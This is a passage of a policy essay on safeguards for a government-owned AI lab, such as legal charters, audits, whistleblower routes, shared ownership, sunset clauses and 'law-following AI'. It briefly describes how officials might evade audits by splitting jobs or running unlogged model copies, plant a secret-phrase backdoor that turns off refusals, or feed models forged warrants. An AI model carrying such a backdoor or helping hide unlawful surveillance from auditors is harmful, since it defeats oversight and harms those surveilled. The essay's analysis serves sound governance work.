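In the law that creates the lab, Congress could forbid uses such as monitoring lawful political activity, choosing whom to prosecute and writing campaign material. A good model is a 1998 tax law that makes it a crime for the president, the vice-president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular person, or to stop an audit. Tax officials who receive such a request must report it. Under a similar charter, the president's staff would commit a crime by passing on an order to monitor lawful political activity, even if the lab refused it.

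The tax law's exemption for the attorney general shows how a president might get round a charter. The attorney general could describe the monitoring as an investigation of foreign influence and ask the lab for help.

Something like this has happened before. A 1978 law required warrants for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants, and Justice Department lawyers advised that this was legal. The public learned of the program in 2005.

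Secrecy also makes a charter hard to enforce in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a later surveillance law because the people who sued could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Opponents whom the lab secretly monitored would have the same difficulty. Congress could let a special court inspect the lab's records and appoint lawyers to argue against the government, but the court would still depend on officials to hand over complete records.

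A charter should also protect the privacy of the lab's own customers. Huddleston and DeHaven ask whether a stake in AI companies would give the government personal data it could not otherwise obtain. If the state lab ran a popular chatbot, some of the 5,000 opponents would already have discussed their plans with it. The charter could require the lab to delete conversations quickly and to demand a warrant before handing over any it still held.

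### Audits and whistleblowers

Auditors need records of how officials use the models, but not of what ordinary customers ask. The lab could log every government job and keep copies with a court and an office of Congress. Suppose officials submit a million jobs a day, 50 of them belong to a surveillance programme, and auditors check 1,000 at random. The auditors would have about a 5 percent chance of picking at least one of the 50 on a given day, and about a 99 percent chance of doing so within 90 days.

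This assumes that auditors would recognise the surveillance. Officials could divide the work into innocent-looking pieces, or run a copy of the model on a computer that keeps no log. Auditors would then depend on an employee who knew about the surveillance to report it.

Secrecy can keep even senior politicians from learning about a government project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the wartime atomic bomb project, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests several remedies, including strong protection for whistleblowers and a culture of internal debate.

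Whistleblowers need more than one place to report wrongdoing. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The law could let the lab's employees go to a court or to members of Congress from either party instead. But a president could still revoke the employees' security clearances, and as the lab automates its work, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

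### Separating research from computing

Schneier and Sanders propose running a nationalised lab's research like a national laboratory's and its computing through local or regional utilities. The utilities would sell computing nationwide, and regulators would make them balance customers' bills against the need to raise money for new equipment.

This plan is meant to make AI a public good, but it would also divide control of the technology. Researchers would have the models and decide how to train them, but the utilities would have most of the machines. A president who wanted to replace disloyal officials with millions of AI agents would need the utilities' help, and some utilities might refuse.

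The division would not stop the surveillance of 5,000 people, because the government already owns enough computers for a job that costs $200 a day. The research half would also remain exposed to pressure from the president, because most national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy and the president chooses the department's head.

### Sharing ownership with allies

A government could also share the lab with other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a partnership with allies and private companies, and compares it to the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads that programme, and allies contribute money and get limited access. The paper ranks three kinds of AI project, with 1 as the best.

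| Quality | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are judgements. The national project ranks worst on misuse because it concentrates so much power in one government. Allies and companies would expect Washington to consult them, which would make a secret plan harder to carry out.

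But the paper predicts that the US government would make the final decisions, because it would not want to be outvoted by its partners. Allies could object or leave, but the computers would be in the United States under American guard, so the president would still have the model if an ally left in protest at the surveillance. Allies that depend on the United States for defence might also decide that the treatment of American opposition politicians was not their concern.

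Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes a more ambitious proposal for an international project with a monopoly on artificial general intelligence, partly to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The project's model is Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment and some decisions needed a large majority. Giving other countries votes would restrain a US president more than consulting them would. But the US government would have to give other governments power over labs that it had just spent up to $1.8 trillion to buy.

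### Sharing ownership with investors

Bostrom proposes opening ownership to investors around the world as an alternative to nationalisation. Frontier labs would be listed companies, and foreign governments could buy shares up to a limit, such as 20 percent for any one country. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and each company's charter would require closer internal oversight than usual. The host government would regulate the labs but promise, ideally by treaty, not to seize them.

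A company could make the promise more credible by putting some of its data centres abroad or giving foreign governments a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres. If the machines needed at least four messages to keep running, six countries could stop them by withholding their messages. But those countries would first have to learn about the surveillance, and a president could avoid the switch by moving the model to other machines.

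Bostrom argues that this arrangement creates a "dual veto" because both the company and the government would hold significant power. That makes it the best of these ownership plans for resisting the surveillance order. The company could refuse and sue, as Anthropic did, and powerful investors at home and abroad would have money at stake.

The plan is much weaker as an answer to regulatory capture. In the single-company version, Bostrom suggests the government could restrict competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust law. The state would then be protecting a private monopoly. Bostrom wants political and business elites to own shares so they will oppose expropriation, but those shares would also give them a reason to defend any rule that kept out competitors. The version with several companies avoids the monopoly but differs much less from the present arrangement.

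Bostrom also thinks worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American public lab, which would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything), an American lab would score about 0.96, while Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Among Americans, a public lab would be more equal, because it would in principle belong to all citizens equally, whereas the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares. Bostrom is not strongly committed to the proposal and developed it mainly so that people could compare it with others.

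### Models that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the safeguard into the model. A law-following AI does what its user wants but refuses to break important laws, such as the Constitution and core criminal law, even for a senior official. If the president told it to read opponents' messages without a warrant, it would refuse because doing so would violate the Fourth Amendment, much as IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters locked Nixon's enemies list in his safe instead of investigating the people on it.

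O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users but have no commitment to the law. The risk of prison or a lawsuit can deter a human official from breaking the law, but it doesn't deter an AI. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person and the state may be immune.

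*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that the government test whether its AI agents follow the law before using them in sensitive work, and that Congress fund only agents that pass. Courts could also overturn decisions made by agents that do not follow the law, and chips could be designed not to run such agents.

Current models are probably good enough at law for this. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a model from 2022 earned no better than a B in law school exams, while one from 2025 earned several A+ grades. A bigger problem is that officials could mislead the model about the facts, by showing it a forged warrant or by dividing the surveillance among many copies so that none saw the whole programme.

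Somebody also has to decide what the law means. A model could predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the president never reach a court. The Justice Department issues interpretations for the whole executive branch, as it did for Bush's surveillance programme. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could make the government use models that reject such an interpretation. If the models followed judges instead, one judge might change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving these disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

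Control of training is the harder problem. Congress could list the laws that matter and have an outside body test each model, but the state lab would still train the models, and the government could order a second version that never refuses. It could also hide a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that turns off refusals. Requiring several institutions to approve every new version would help only if the government could not run an unapproved one.

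Law-following AI therefore offers more protection when the government cannot retrain the model, which is more likely if a private company keeps the weights. It is also useful without nationalisation. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* expects governments to increasingly use the most powerful models in the armed forces, policing and surveillance, which they can do with models they buy.

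### An end date

Congress could make public ownership expire after, say, four years unless it voted to continue. The lab would then not pass by default from a good government to a bad one. In the earlier example, the chance that every government in charge is good would be 80 percent over one presidential term and 41 percent over four.

Temporary control often lasts longer than people expect. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac during the 2008 financial crisis, and it still controlled them 17 years later. A president could cite a crisis to ask for an extension, or could give up control of the lab but keep a copy of its models and use it to continue the surveillance.

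The law would also have to specify who gets the lab. If Congress sold it while the restriction on competitors was still in force, the buyers would pay a price that included the extra profits expected from the restriction, and would then have a strong incentive to defend those profits. A president might also arrange to sell the lab cheaply to a political ally. Transferring the lab to a nonprofit would avoid creating new shareholders. Schneier and Sanders mention returning OpenAI to its nonprofit roots or moving both labs into universities, although they prefer government agencies. A nonprofit would still need billions of dollars for computing, and whoever provided the money could gain influence over it.

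### Who enforces the safeguards

All these protections depend on people to enforce them. A charter needs judges to uphold it and officials who obey their rulings, and audits work only if engineers do not hide computers from the auditors. Adding another body to watch the auditors does not solve this, because someone would still have to make the lab obey that body.

Suppose the lab has five safeguards, and each has an even chance of stopping the surveillance. If they work independently, all five fail about 3 percent of the time. Now suppose that none of the safeguards works without the courts, and that there is a 20 percent chance the president can ignore the courts. The surveillance then succeeds about 22 percent of the time, and adding more safeguards of the same kind could not bring that below 20 percent. Good design can make a fairly trustworthy government a much safer owner, but it cannot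 make up for courts that officials ignore.

Safeguards can be worth having even when they fail to stop an abuse. A president who has to dismiss directors, forge warrants and train a second model needs more time and more helpers, and any helper might refuse or talk. If the surveillance takes ten months to set up instead of a week, an election may come first. Publicity does not guarantee a good result. After the public learned of Bush's programme, Congress authorised much of it in 2008 and barred lawsuits against the phone companies that had helped. But legislators had to vote on it in public, and voters could hold them responsible.
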